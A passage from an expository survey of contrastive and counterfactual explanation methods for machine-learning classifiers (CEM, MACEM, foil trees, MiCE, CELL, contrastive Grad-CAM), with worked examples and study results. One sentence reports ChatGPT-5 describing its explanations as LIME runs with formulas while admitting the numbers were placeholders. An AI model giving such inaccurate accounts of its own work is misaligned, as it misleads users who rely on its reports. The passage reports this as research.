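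In all three experiments, when the researchers fed the results back into the classifiers, every pertinent positive kept the original class and every pertinent negative changed it. The search almost guarantees this 100% score, because it returns only δ that have already passed the same test. The score shows that the search found a δ for every input, but not whether a smaller one existed or whether the δ it found would help anyone.

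### Which foil, and what counts as absent

The basic method doesn't let the user choose the foil. Its hinge loss compares the fact with whichever other class is strongest, so the search tends to move to the nearest class. One of the medium-risk invoices could have become either low risk or high risk. CEM found high risk to be closer, so its explanation was that the vendor was not on a list of forbidden parties. Dhurandhar and colleagues present this automatic choice as an advantage, but a vendor who wanted to know why the invoice was not low risk would not learn that from the explanation.

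CEM's pertinent positive and pertinent negative resemble the present and absent causes in Lipton's difference condition, but they need not correspond to each other, because CEM searches for them separately. The pertinent positive must lead the model to score the original class above all the others, while the pertinent negative concerns only the class that its own search happened to reach.

The method also requires a definition of "absent". For white digits on a black background, black can stand for nothing, so brightening a pixel adds ink, but for black digits on white it would erase ink. The explanation of the biography also depends on how the developer encoded the data. If the fourth feature were "no mention of a hospital", and the surgeon formula were adjusted to keep the classifier's outputs the same, all four features of the biography would equal 1. There would then be nothing to add,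 and so no pertinent negative.

Users of CEM have to decide for themselves which feature values count as background. Seldon's documentation for its Alibi software library says this choice is important. The library's example, *Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) applied to Iris dataset*, uses the median of each flower measurement, although a median petal length does not mean that the petal is absent. The example calls this assumption naive.

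### Tables of mixed data: MACEM

*Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) made this choice explicit. Its method, MACEM, gives every feature a base value, at which the feature carries no signal. Ideally the user supplies these values. Otherwise MACEM uses the median for numerical features and the most common value for categorical ones, on the grounds that rare values are more informative. For example, most people in a set of health records do not have cancer, so a record of cancer is more informative than its absence. To find a pertinent positive, MACEM may move features only towards their base values. For a pertinent negative, it must keep each feature at least as far from its base value as in the original input.

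MACEM searches over categories by placing them on a scale from 0 (most common) to 1 (rarest). If value A occurs 11 times, B six times and C once, they go to 0, 0.5 and 1. The program rounds to the nearest real category before querying the model. MACEM estimates the model's gradients by changing the input slightly in random directions and measuring how the class probabilities change, so it can explain decision trees and other models that have no gradients.

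MACEM treats a feature as absent when it has its typical, or base, value, so a pertinent negative cannot move a feature closer to that value. Suppose the base value for income is the median, and a loan applicant earns 10,000 less. Even if a rise of 5,000 would have been enough to get the loan, MACEM cannot give it as a pertinent negative. The smallest rise allowed is 20,000, which puts the applicant 10,000 above the median.

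On five datasets, MACEM's positives and negatives again passed the class test 100% of the time. Stand-ins built from LIME's output changed the class in 9% to 49% of cases, but LIME was not designed to produce such changes. A finance expert also reviewed a sample of 50 without knowing which method had produced each explanation. For a decision tree, the expert found 41 positives and 39 negatives from MACEM reasonable, compared with about 34 and 15 from LIME. A neuroscientist gave similar ratings to explanations of a model that predicts whether molecules smell pleasant.

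A decision tree also allows a more direct check, because anyone can read the path an input took through it. For over 80% of inputs in the credit and smell datasets, the features in the positives matched the upper branches of that path, and those in the negatives matched the lower ones. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the experts' approval, because it compares the explanation with what the model did.

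### Colour images: CEM-MAF

A colour photograph has no obvious background value, and making a pixel redder adds nothing that a person would recognize. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, therefore define addition using attributes such as makeup or a fringe. Their method, CEM-MAF, scores the image for each attribute. To find a pertinent negative, it penalizes any drop in these scores and tries to raise as few of them as possible. A separate network trained to generate realistic images keeps the result looking like a photograph. To find a pertinent positive, CEM-MAF divides the image into about 200 patches and keeps as few as it can.

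Luss and colleagues tested this on a classifier that sorted celebrity faces into eight classes by age, sex and whether the person was smiling. For one unsmiling man, the pertinent negative was high cheekbones, which would have led the classifier to label him as smiling. The pertinent positives contained 16 image patches on average, and these alone were always enough for the classifier to assign the same class. The patches that LIME selected, about 75 per image, were enough only 30% of the time. For skin lesions, which had no labelled attributes, the method used features such as roundness that a network had learned without labels. Its explanation for one melanoma diagnosis was that the lesion was not rounder, since a rounder one would have been classified as an ordinary mole.

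These explanations are only as reliable as the attribute detectors. The detector for "oval face" was right on 63.7% of test images, yet the explanation of why the classifier called one woman young consists entirely of the absence of an oval face. The rule that a pertinent negative may only add attributes is enforced here only by a penalty, so the search sometimes breaks it. For example, one pertinent negative changed the classification from woman to man partly by removing the woman's fringe.

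The penalties can even determine the foil. In one version of the search, a young smiling man became an old smiling woman through the addition of brown hair, makeup and a fringe. When the researchers penalized the number of added attributes, adding a single attribute turned the same photograph into a young man who was not smiling. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) reports that tuning CEM-MAF is difficult and takes a lot of computation, and that the method's negatives do not lie on the decision boundary, where two classes tie. The confidence margin makes this likely by pushing the search past the boundary.

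Luss and colleagues also asked 200 online workers with jobs in information technology to rate explanations of the face classifier. The workers rated CEM-MAF slightly more useful than LIME and Grad-CAM, a method that produces heatmaps. The advantage came from the pertinent negatives, while the positives did about as well as Grad-CAM. The format may account for some of the preference, because the negatives stated the changed attributes in words and the other explanations were pictures that the workers had to interpret. The workers also rated how well they understood the classifier, but the study did not test their understanding.

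### Is a pertinent negative just a counterfactual?

In *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2020) argue that computing a pertinent negative is the same problem as computing a counterfactual explanation. They define a pertinent negative as the δ with the smallest ‖δ‖₁ for which the model assigns x₀ + δ to a chosen class Q. Finding this δ is equivalent to the usual counterfactual search for the input x′ = x₀ + δ nearest to x₀ that the model places in Q. The user can therefore choose Q as the foil, and any algorithm that finds counterfactuals will also find pertinent negatives.

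The argument works because Artelt and Hammer let δ be any change, dropping CEM's rule that pertinent negatives may only add to the input. Under their definition, removing the mention of teeth could be a pertinent negative for "dentist", even though an explanation can't cite the absence of something the biography mentions. In CEM's original sense, a pertinent negative is a counterfactual that uses only additions. The search is much the same, but CEM presents the additions it finds as features the actual input lacks.

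Artelt and Hammer do not treat pertinent positives as counterfactuals, and they give a separate algorithm for them. It has two phases and corrects the kind of shrinking that reduced the mention of teeth in the biography to a third. The first phase minimizes the total of the feature values while keeping the class, which switches off as many features as possible. The second leaves those features off and moves the remaining ones as close as it can to their original values, which would restore the mention of teeth to 1. On a dataset of iris flowers, with a linear classifier, the second phase cut the average distance from the original values from 0.62 to 0.01.

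For a linear classifier with two classes, a program can find an exact smallest pertinent positive if the features that remain must keep their original values. It calculates how much each feature contributes to the output, then adds the contributions from largest to smallest until the total is enough to decide the class. In the choice between dentist and surgeon, teeth contribute 3, the degree 0 and operating −2.5, so the program stops after teeth. The two-phase algorithm found pertinent positives with as few features as this exact method on all four test datasets.

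The smallest pertinent positive may also be empty. If the dentist formula included a constant of 0.1, the classifier would output "dentist" even for a biography with no clues, so no clue would be needed to keep that output. Artelt and Hammer suggest giving only the pertinent negative in such cases. On images of handwritten digits, their smallest positives often contained very few pixels or none. When they required the positives to resemble the training data, they looked like digits again, much as they had with CEM's autoencoder.

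CEM now appears in benchmarks as one counterfactual method among many. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a library of 14 methods, but leaves it out of the main comparison of methods that explain single inputs, which plots seven others. For *FCx*, Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) ran a version of CEM from another library on four tables of personal data, such as census and law school records. Between 54.6% and 86.7% of CEM's results reached the target class, while several other methods reached 100% on most of the tables. CEM's perfect scores from 2018 evidently do not carry over to every implementation and dataset. The Alan Turing Institute warns on its *Contrastive Explanation Method* page that CEM's results can be highly sensitive to its settings, and that the method has to solve a new optimization problem for every input.

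CEM changed the fewest features of any method on all four tables, but these counts may not be reliable. On the census data, it changed an average of 0.51 features, yet 86.7% of the results had switched class, which requires changing at least one feature each time. The two figures are compatible only if they cover different examples or if small changes were not counted. Many of the results were also useless as advice. On one income dataset, only 22% obeyed the rule that a person's age cannot go down.

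## Searching for the smallest change that produces the foil

CEM's search ends at whichever class is easiest to reach, but in a targeted counterfactual search the user names the foil, Q. A program then looks for the input closest to the actual one that would make the model output Q. The program may change the input in any direction, whereas a pertinent negative only adds to it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving the results to people affected by automated decisions. A bank that refused a loan to someone earning £30,000 might say that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. The applicant could use this to understand the refusal, contest it or plan a better application, without learning how the model works.

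Researchers judge whether the result is valid, meaning the model outputs the foil for the changed input, and minimal, meaning no smaller change would have been enough.

### The objective and the choice of distance

Let x be the actual input, f(x′) the model's output for a changed input x′, and y′ the output the user asks about. The program minimizes

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes outputs far from the target, and d measures how far the input has moved. The program solves the problem repeatedly with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to y′. Ordinary algorithms for training neural networks can run this search by adjusting the input instead of the weights, which stay fixed.

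The choice of d strongly affects which changes the search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The network predicted a below-average result for a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. When the researchers used ordinary Euclidean distance to search for changes that would bring the prediction up to average, the search raised the grade average to an impossible 8.4 and the exam score to 20.6. Grade averages cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an enormous change in grade average counted as a short distance.

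The researchers then divided each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies in the data, and added up the absolute values. This time the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. As in CEM, summing absolute values favours changing only a few features.

### The closest change for a linear classifier

When the scores are weighted sums, as in the occupation classifier, no search is needed. The contrast direction u is the fact's weights minus the foil's. For the clues degree, teeth, operating and hospital, in that order, the weights are (2, 3, 0.5, 0) for dentist and (2, 0, 3, 1) for surgeon, so u = (0, 3, −2.5, −1). The logit difference is u·x, the sum of each clue multiplied by its entry in u. For the biography (1, 1, 1, 0), this difference is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5.

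A change δ to the input alters the logit difference by u·δ, so the two occupations tie when u·δ = −0.5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |u·δ| ≤ ‖u‖‖δ‖, so a δ that produces the tie must have length at least 0.5/‖u‖. It has exactly that length only when it points along −u. Here ‖u‖ = √16.25 ≈ 4.03, so the minimum length is about 0.124. The smallest change is −(0.5/16.25)u, or about (0, −0.092, 0.077, 0.031), and any further step in that direction makes the output "surgeon". The degree does not change because its entry in u is 0.

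A different distance measure gives a different answer:

| Distance | Smallest change that reaches a tie or "surgeon" |
|---|---|
| Euclidean | Teeth down 0.092, operating up 0.077, hospital up 0.031 |
| Sum of absolute changes | Teeth down 0.167 |
| Number of whole clues changed | Remove the teeth, or add a hospital |

Only the last row describes biographies that someone could write.

With three or more classes, the nearest tie between fact and foil may be at a point that the model assigns to a third class. For "dentist" against "accountant", u is (3, 3, 0.5, 0) and the nearest tie is about 1.52 away. At that point both occupations score 0.07, the degree and teeth clues are slightly negative, and "surgeon" scores highest, at 2.33. The search must therefore require the foil to outscore every other class and allow only possible inputs. With both requirements, it correctly finds no change that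 produces "accountant".

### Foil trees

Many models have no simple formula, and users may prefer a rule to a list of altered numbers. The method that van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018) propose in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* takes a model, an input and a foil, and returns the conditions that the input would have to meet to count as the foil. It has four main steps:

1. Collect or generate data points, and label each with the model's own output.
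2. Train a decision tree to separate the foil from all other classes, giving more weight to points near the input.
3. Find the leaf of the tree that contains the input, and then the nearest leaf that predicts the foil, counting the decisions between them.
4. Delete the conditions that the two leaves share, and merge any remaining ones that concern the same feature.

For the dentist biography, two trees that both reproduce the classifier's choice perfectly can give different explanations, depending on the order of their checks. If one tree checks for teeth, then operating, then a hospital, the nearest "surgeon" leaf differs only in the last check, so the explanation is that the biography mentions no hospital. If the other checks for a hospital first and teeth second, the nearest "surgeon" leaf is for biographies that don't mention teeth, so the explanation is that this one does.

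Across three small datasets and four types of classifier, the explanations contained 1.33 conditions on average, although the inputs had between 4 and 13 features. For three of the four diabetes classifiers, the average was below one because the method sometimes found no difference. The trees matched the models' outputs with an average F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement, but that score describes each tree as a whole. The researchers did not test individual explanations by changing the inputs as suggested and running them through the original model, so the validity of those explanations is unknown.

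The paper's sample dialogue shows how an unchecked rule can mislead a user. It states that an iris classified as setosa would need narrower petals to be a versicolor. This appears to swap the two species, since setosas have the narrower petals, but a user who knew nothing about irises would have no reason to doubt it.

### Swapping regions between images

Optimizing an image's pixels directly rarely produces anything a person can interpret. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) instead take the changes from a second image that the model already classifies as the foil. Their bird classifier divides each image into a 7 × 7 grid and computes 512 numbers for each cell before choosing a species. The program tries replacing each cell in the first image with each cell in the second. It keeps the swap that most raises the foil's probability, and repeats the search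 until the foil is more probable than the fact. The user sees the matching regions, such as the beak of a crested auklet beside the beak of a red-faced cormorant.

Handwritten digits needed an average of 2.67 swaps. Birds needed 5.3 when the foil was a similar species and 7.4 when it was a random one. The explanations depended on the foil, as they should. The most important cell in the original picture stayed the same 78% of the time when the researchers used a different picture of the same foil species, but only 42% of the time when they changed the foil species.

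But many swaps made little anatomical sense. The two regions showed the same body part only 20% of the time, and in one case the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) required both regions to contain the same part, which made the explanations 27% more semantically consistent than a competing method's. The swaps also take place among the network's internal numbers, and the composite pictures in the paper only illustrate them, so a real photograph might not produce the same combination and change the output.

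Goyal and colleagues also used the explanations to teach people to tell similar birds apart. When a learner chose the wrong species in training, the program highlighted the regions that distinguished it from the correct one. In later tests without help, 26 machine-learning students averaged 78.8% after this training, 74.3% after training with Grad-CAM heatmaps and 71.1% after being told only that they were wrong. The researchers had only 51% confidence in the advantage over heatmaps, which could easily be chance, and 87% confidence in the advantage over no explanation, which is also below the usual standard.

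### Editing text

There are far more ways to change a text than a table, and most produce gibberish. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) use a second language model to propose edits that keep the text fluent. MiCE takes a text, a classifier and a foil, and works in two stages.

The first stage trains the second model, the editor, to fill gaps in texts. MiCE removes the words that most affect the classifier's score for a label, as measured by their gradients. The editor receives the label and the remaining text, and learns to restore the missing words. In the second stage, MiCE removes words from the text it has to explain and gives the editor the foil as the label, so that the editor fills the gaps with words that suit the foil. MiCE tries removing different shares of the text, up to 55%, and generates 15 versions for each share.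 It keeps the three versions to which the classifier gives the highest foil probability, and edits them further if none has changed the output.

| Task | Texts that reached the foil | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 100% | 17.3% |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 91.5% | 33.1% |

The training stage mainly made MiCE's edits smaller. Without it, MiCE still changed the output for 99.5% of the film reviews, but it changed 36% of the words. Even the trained version does not guarantee the smallest possible edit, since part of an edit might have been enough to change the output. It is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per film review.

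Some edits revealed faults in the classifiers. In one reading passage, Mark thanks George for "those two trips" in George's plane, joking that it was both his first and his last. The model answered that Mark had flown in the plane twice rather than once. When MiCE removed the mention of two trips, the model answered correctly, which suggests that it had relied on the literal wording of the joke. In one very positive film review, changing the rating from 7/10 to 4/10 was enough to make the output negative. Ross and colleagues examined 902 small edits and found that MiCE removed and inserted ratings far more often than their frequency in reviews would predict. The classifier had apparently learned to give the rating more weight than the rest of the review.

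### When the output is a whole reply

A chatbot's reply does not belong to one of a fixed set of classes, so the user cannot name a foil in the usual way. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, replace the foil with a scoring function g, which measures how far a new reply differs from the original in some respect the user cares about. The task is then to find the prompt x closest to the original prompt x₀ for which

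g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

Here LLM(x) is the model's reply to x, and δ is the smallest difference that counts. One scoring function uses a separate model to estimate whether the new reply contradicts the old one. Another estimates whether the new reply is less helpful.

CELL splits the prompt into words or short phrases, replaces some of them using a gap-filling model, and scores the replies to the edited prompts. It then continues from the most promising prompts until a score passes the threshold or it reaches its limit on model calls. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B gave the opposite answer about political trends when CELL changed a question about right-wing conservatism to one about conservatism.

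CELL succeeded on 88% to 95% of prompts with the helpfulness score, depending on the model and the length of the phrases it replaced, and on 58% to 79% with the contradiction score. The edits amounted to 16% to 32% of the prompt's length. When the researchers asked a language model to write the contrastive prompts itself, its prompts produced a contradictory reply 12% to 15% of the time, compared with 75% to 85% for CELL in the same experiment. CELL's rate was higher when the model chose its words more randomly, perhaps because such a model sometimes contradicts itself even on the same prompt. Rerunning the original prompts would show how much of the success was due to the edits.

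The foil in these experiments is broad. CELL can explain why a model gave its reply rather than a contradictory one, but many replies would contradict it, and the user does not choose which one serves as the foil.

### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

Asking a language model which change would have altered its answer takes much less computation than searching for that change. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether the replies are true. They built three small datasets, each containing every combination of two to four features. In one, models predicted from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every combination, so they knew the smallest change that would alter its answer. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and checked it in a new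 conversation.

When the seven models could make any change, 97.1% of their counterfactuals on the income data were valid, but most were far from minimal. OpenAI's o3 produced valid counterfactuals every time on all three datasets, but on the heart disease data it overshot the nearest valid change by half the width of the dataset. When asked what would make a house cost more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, only 36.3% of the models' counterfactuals on the income data were valid. Across all models and datasets, 14.9% of the answers were exactly minimal, up from 2.9% without that instruction.

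Arithmetic does not explain these failures, since o3 identified the closest of four options in all 1,000 trials of a separate test. Random variation does not explain them either, since 91.4% of one Llama model's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the prediction question. The researchers read 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's written reasoning and found that none of them contained an attempt to predict the model's own answer. The samples discussed the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. Instructing the model to predict its own answer raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

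More recent results are mixed. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications would change. The share of successful edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the edits generally stayed close to the original text. This is evidence that language models can do the task. But closeness to the original is a weaker standard than Mayne and colleagues' test, because a small edit may still be much larger than necessary. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that asking a model to name its key evidence first made its edits more plausible but less faithful. The edits were smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked, but they changed the model's classification less often.

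*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and a small Llama model on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. When the models changed whole fields of a record, 63% to 81% of their counterfactuals were valid. Search methods scored 82% to 100%, but one is guaranteed a perfect score because it copies values from other records until the answer flips. The study did not measure how close the changes were to minimal. When asked how it had produced its explanations, ChatGPT-5 often described running the LIME algorithm, complete with formulas, but several of its replies included a statement that the numbers were placeholders.

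A model's own suggestions can still save work. Teofili and colleagues used them to decide which fields or words a search method should try first. The combined method was about as reliable as a full search but used between a tenth and a hundredth of the tokens.

### Too many answers, and strange ones

An input may have many equally good counterfactuals that are valid and minimal, like the two single-clue changes to the dentist biography. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits of 76 film reviews with people's edits of the same reviews. The edits were similar in size, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people changed. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving the user several different counterfactuals, which a program can find by starting its search from different points.

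Even when several counterfactuals leave a feature unchanged, the model may still use it. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for both Black students in the researchers' table changed the recorded race to white and raised the exam score, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students came from the same network but never changed race.

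The closest input may also be one that could never occur. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, notes that a counterfactual may be clinically useless if it takes an implausible or excessive change to alter the diagnosis. MiCE addresses this problem by producing fluent text, and *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) lets the user restrict changes to one part of an image. Such restrictions make the result easier to understand, but they also prevent the search from finding some of the model's stranger behaviour.

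Adversarial examples come from the same optimization problem as counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues describe one well-known method of attacking image classifiers as a search for counterfactuals under another name. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent.

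Freiesleben (2020) argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that the two differ in purpose and definition. An adversarial example must make the model wrong, but a counterfactual need not. A counterfactual should also be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example can be further away. Freiesleben's example of an attack is a loan applicant who claims to own two more pets than she does. If the false claim changed the bank's decision, it would also be an excellent explanation, because it would show that the model relies on the number of pets.

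Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and conclude that the difference must lie in what the changes mean to people. In an image of a bird, for example, a faint pattern of altered pixels can be a valid counterfactual and a smaller change than any to the beak or wing, but it gives the user no reason they can recognize. Requiring a smaller change can therefore make the explanation worse.

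Most searches also ignore causal links between features. A counterfactual from Wachter and colleagues' diabetes model could change a woman's number of pregnancies without changing her age or weight. They defend this partly because accurate causal models are hard to build, and partly because a person checking their record for errors needs to consider each entry separately. This defence works well for explaining the model, which receives only the numbers and would respond to a changed number in the same way whatever caused the change. It works less well for advice, because someone who changes jobs to earn more may also change other entries on their application. Research on algorithmic recourse (the steps a person could take to get a better decision) has therefore adopted Pearl's causal models, as Freiesleben notes.

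### Does it answer "why P rather than Q?"

*Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) also treats counterfactual explanations as distinct from contrastive ones, but a good counterfactual can serve as both. The changed input is the second case that Lipton's difference condition requires. Miller also reports that Lipton requires fact and foil to have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. Keeping the changed input close to the original serves the same purpose. If the classifier would have answered "surgeon" without the mention of teeth, then "because the biography mentions teeth" is a good answer to "Why dentist rather than surgeon?"

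The answer is less informative when the change is larger than necessary. The enormous house o3 described would certainly cost more than $1.5 million, but the description does not show which features of the actual house kept the prediction below that price.

A contrastive question, such as "Why dentist rather than accountant?", can have an answer even when it has no counterfactual. Ross and colleagues call their edits only one form of contrastive explanation.

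The hardest cases are valid, minimal changes that don't show why the model gave its original answer. The smallest Euclidean change to the dentist biography increases the operating clue from 1 to 1.077. That clue already favours "surgeon", so it doesn't explain why the model answered "dentist". The search increases it only because that helps to close the gap between the two answers. Similarly, a bank might refuse a loan to someone with a high income and enormous debts, and the smallest change that would get the loan approved might be an even higher income. The applicant would know how to get the loan, but might never learn that the debts were the reason for the refusal.

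## Attributing the difference between two output scores to the input

An attribution method explains a loan refusal using the application as it stands, by dividing an output score among the application's features. It can therefore give weight to the debts that led to the refusal, which the smallest change that would win approval may not involve. Dividing the logit of the fact, P, answers "Why P?" To answer "Why P rather than Q?", researchers divide the difference between the logits of P and Q.

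### One map minus another

Gradient × input, one of the simplest attribution methods, multiplies each feature's value by the gradient of the score with respect to that feature. In the occupation classifier, the gradients are the weights in the formulas, and the four clues in the biography have the values 1, 1, 1 and 0.

| Score to divide | Degree | Teeth | Operating | Hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
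| Dentist | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Surgeon | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Accountant | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Dentist minus surgeon | 0 | 3 | −2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dentist minus accountant | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 6.5 |

The gradient of a difference is the difference of the two gradients, so each contrastive row is the fact's row minus the foil's. The same subtraction works for any attribution method that is linear in the output.

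As expected, the degree contributes nothing to the comparison with "surgeon", but in the comparison with "accountant" it counts as much as the teeth. A search for a changed input could not have shown this, since no biography produces "accountant". Operating gets −2.5 against "surgeon", so it is a reason for the foil. Lipton gave no rule for contrasts in which some differences favour the fact and others the foil, but here we can add them up, and the 3 points for the teeth outweigh the 2.5 for operating. In a neural network, the shares may not add up to the logit difference, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

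Another weakness of attributions to a single logit is that they can change even when the model's probabilities do not, as *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) points out. Suppose we add 10 to the degree's weight in all three formulas. Every score rises by 10 for anyone with a degree, so the probabilities and the output stay the same. The attribution for "dentist" now gives the degree 12 points and the teeth only 3, but the two contrastive rows do not change.

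The zero for the hospital is misleading, because the absence of a hospital is one of the reasons for "dentist". The gradient of the logit difference has an entry of −1 for the hospital, but gradient × input gives every absent feature a score of zero. One remedy is to multiply the gradient by the difference between the input and a chosen baseline, instead of by the input. With a baseline biography that mentions all four clues, the absent hospital gets (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 point in favour of "dentist". But the other three clues then score zero, because they have the same values as in the baseline. As with CEM, the developer has to decide what counts as absence.

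### A heatmap for a named foil

Attribution methods for image classifiers usually output a heatmap. Grad-CAM computes its heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer, which contains a stack of small grids called channels. Each channel responds to certain visual patterns and records where in the image they occur. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the gradient of a class's score, averaged over that channel, and then adds up the weighted channels.

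*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) keeps this procedure but replaces the class score with a loss. During training, a network's loss measures how far its output is from the correct label. This method treats the foil as the correct label, computes the loss, and passes its gradient back to the last convolutional layer without changing any weights. The gradient shows what separates the network's actual output from the foil.

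For a picture of a spoonbill, ordinary Grad-CAM highlights the bird's body. When the foil is a flamingo, the contrastive heatmap highlights the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in flamingos. For a bull mastiff with the foil "boxer", it highlights the snout, and for a convertible with the foil "coupé", it highlights the roof. On a traffic sign, it highlights the missing lower part of an arrow.

The choice of foil often makes little difference to the heatmap. The network in the bull mastiff example has 1,000 classes, and for most of the 999 possible foils, including "golf ball" and "minibus", the heatmap highlights the dog's face. This is reasonable, since a dog's face distinguishes it from nearly everything that is not a dog. The result suggests that naming a foil helps mainly when the foil is similar to the fact.

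Prabhushankar and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, −log p_Q, where p_Q is the foil's probability. Writing s_k for the logit of class k and p_k for its probability, its gradient is

∇(−log p_Q) = Σ p_k ∇s_k − ∇s_Q

with the sum running over all classes. If the network is almost certain of the fact, this is close to ∇s_P − ∇s_Q, the gradient of the logit difference. Otherwise, other classes influence the result. For the dentist biography with "accountant" as the foil, multiplying by the input gives the degree 3.0 points, the teeth 1.9 and the operating 1.4. The logit difference gave them 3, 3 and 0.5. The operating gains because it supports "surgeon", which has a probability of 38%. The loss therefore answers "Why not accountant?", which is a slightly different question from "Why dentist rather than accountant?"

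The method also works for networks that output a number. One such network rated the quality of a distorted photograph of a lighthouse at 0.58 out of 1. The heatmap for "Why 0.58 rather than 0.75?" marks distortions in the lighthouse, while the one for "rather than 1" also marks the cliff and parts of the sky. Some of this difference may be due to scale, because the loss is the squared error, whose gradient is proportional to the gap between the actual score and the foil. Moving the foil from 0.75 to 1 makes that gap about 2.5 times as large, and the researchers did not normalize these heatmaps.

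All this evidence consists of selected pictures. Prabhushankar and colleagues did not test whether altering the highlighted regions would make the foil more likely.

### All the other classes at once

A user who has no particular foil in mind may want to know why the model chose this class and not any of the others. Wang and Wang show that the gradient of the fact's probability already answers this question. The derivation takes three steps:

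1. Raising the fact's logit s_P raises its probability p_P at the rate p_P(1 − p_P). Raising another class's logit s_k lowers p_P at the rate p_P p_k.
2. By the chain rule, ∇p_P = p_P(1 − p_P)∇s_P − Σ p_P p_k ∇s_k, where the sum covers every class except P.
3. Taking out the common factor gives ∇p_P = p_P(1 − p_P)[∇s_P − Σ α_k ∇s_k], with α_k = p_k / (1 − p_P).

The weights α_k add up to 1, so the expression in square brackets is the fact's gradient minus an average of the other classes' gradients, weighted towards likelier classes. A developer can compute this weighted contrast in a single backward pass by starting from the probability instead of the logit. The weighted contrast also explains one of the odder results from Prabhushankar and colleagues. When they used the fact itself as the foil for a picture of a dog and a cat, the heatmap highlighted the cat. When Q equals P, the gradient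 of their loss is the weighted contrast with its sign reversed, so it shows what counts against the fact.

Earlier methods had either subtracted a plain average of the other classes or subtracted only the strongest one. For "dentist", gradient × input gives:

| Version | Subtracts | Degree | Teeth | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Plain average of surgeon and accountant | 1.5 | 3 | −1 |
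| Max | Surgeon only | 0 | 3 | −2.5 |
| Weighted | 99.8% surgeon, 0.2% accountant | 0.01 | 3 | −2.49 |

The mean version gives "accountant", which the model gave almost no probability, as much influence as "surgeon". The problem is worse with 200 bird species, because most of the subtracted maps cancel out and the result looks almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM. The max version ignores everything but the runner-up, so the heatmaps for the top two classes are exact negatives of each other. In one of Wang and Wang's pictures, only the weighted version showed that the bird's head counted towards the top class, a groove-billed ani, but counted more towards the third, a shiny cowbird.

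The weighted version cannot replace a named foil. If someone asks why the model did not answer "accountant", a map that gives "accountant" a weight of 0.2% is of little use. Wang and Wang note that the comparison can also be limited to any subset of the classes. If the subset contains only one foil, the weighted contrast becomes the logit difference.

The factor p_P(1 − p_P) also causes a numerical problem. It is 0.235 for the dentist biography, but it falls to about 0.001 when a model is 99.9% certain. It scales every feature equally, so it doesn't change their order, but it can make the numbers too small to compute reliably or to compare across inputs. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which traces language models' predictions to their training data, deals with a similar problem by using the log-odds, log(p_P / (1 − p_P)). The gradient of the log-odds is the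 bracketed expression without the factor p_P(1 − p_P).

### Testing the weighted heatmaps

Wang and Wang tested the weighted contrast on nine networks and 50,000 photographs. They changed every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction indicated by each attribution map. Changes based on the weighted map raised the correct class's probability and the networks' accuracy more than changes based on the other maps. Changes based on the gradient of a single logit raised that logit, but a higher logit does not make its class more probable if the rival logits rise by as much.

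In a second experiment, Wang and Wang kept only the image regions that counted in favour of a class, or only those that counted against it, and blurred or blanked out the rest. They then measured how the probability was split between the top two classes. They used images of birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars, and included only those whose second most likely class had a probability above 10%.

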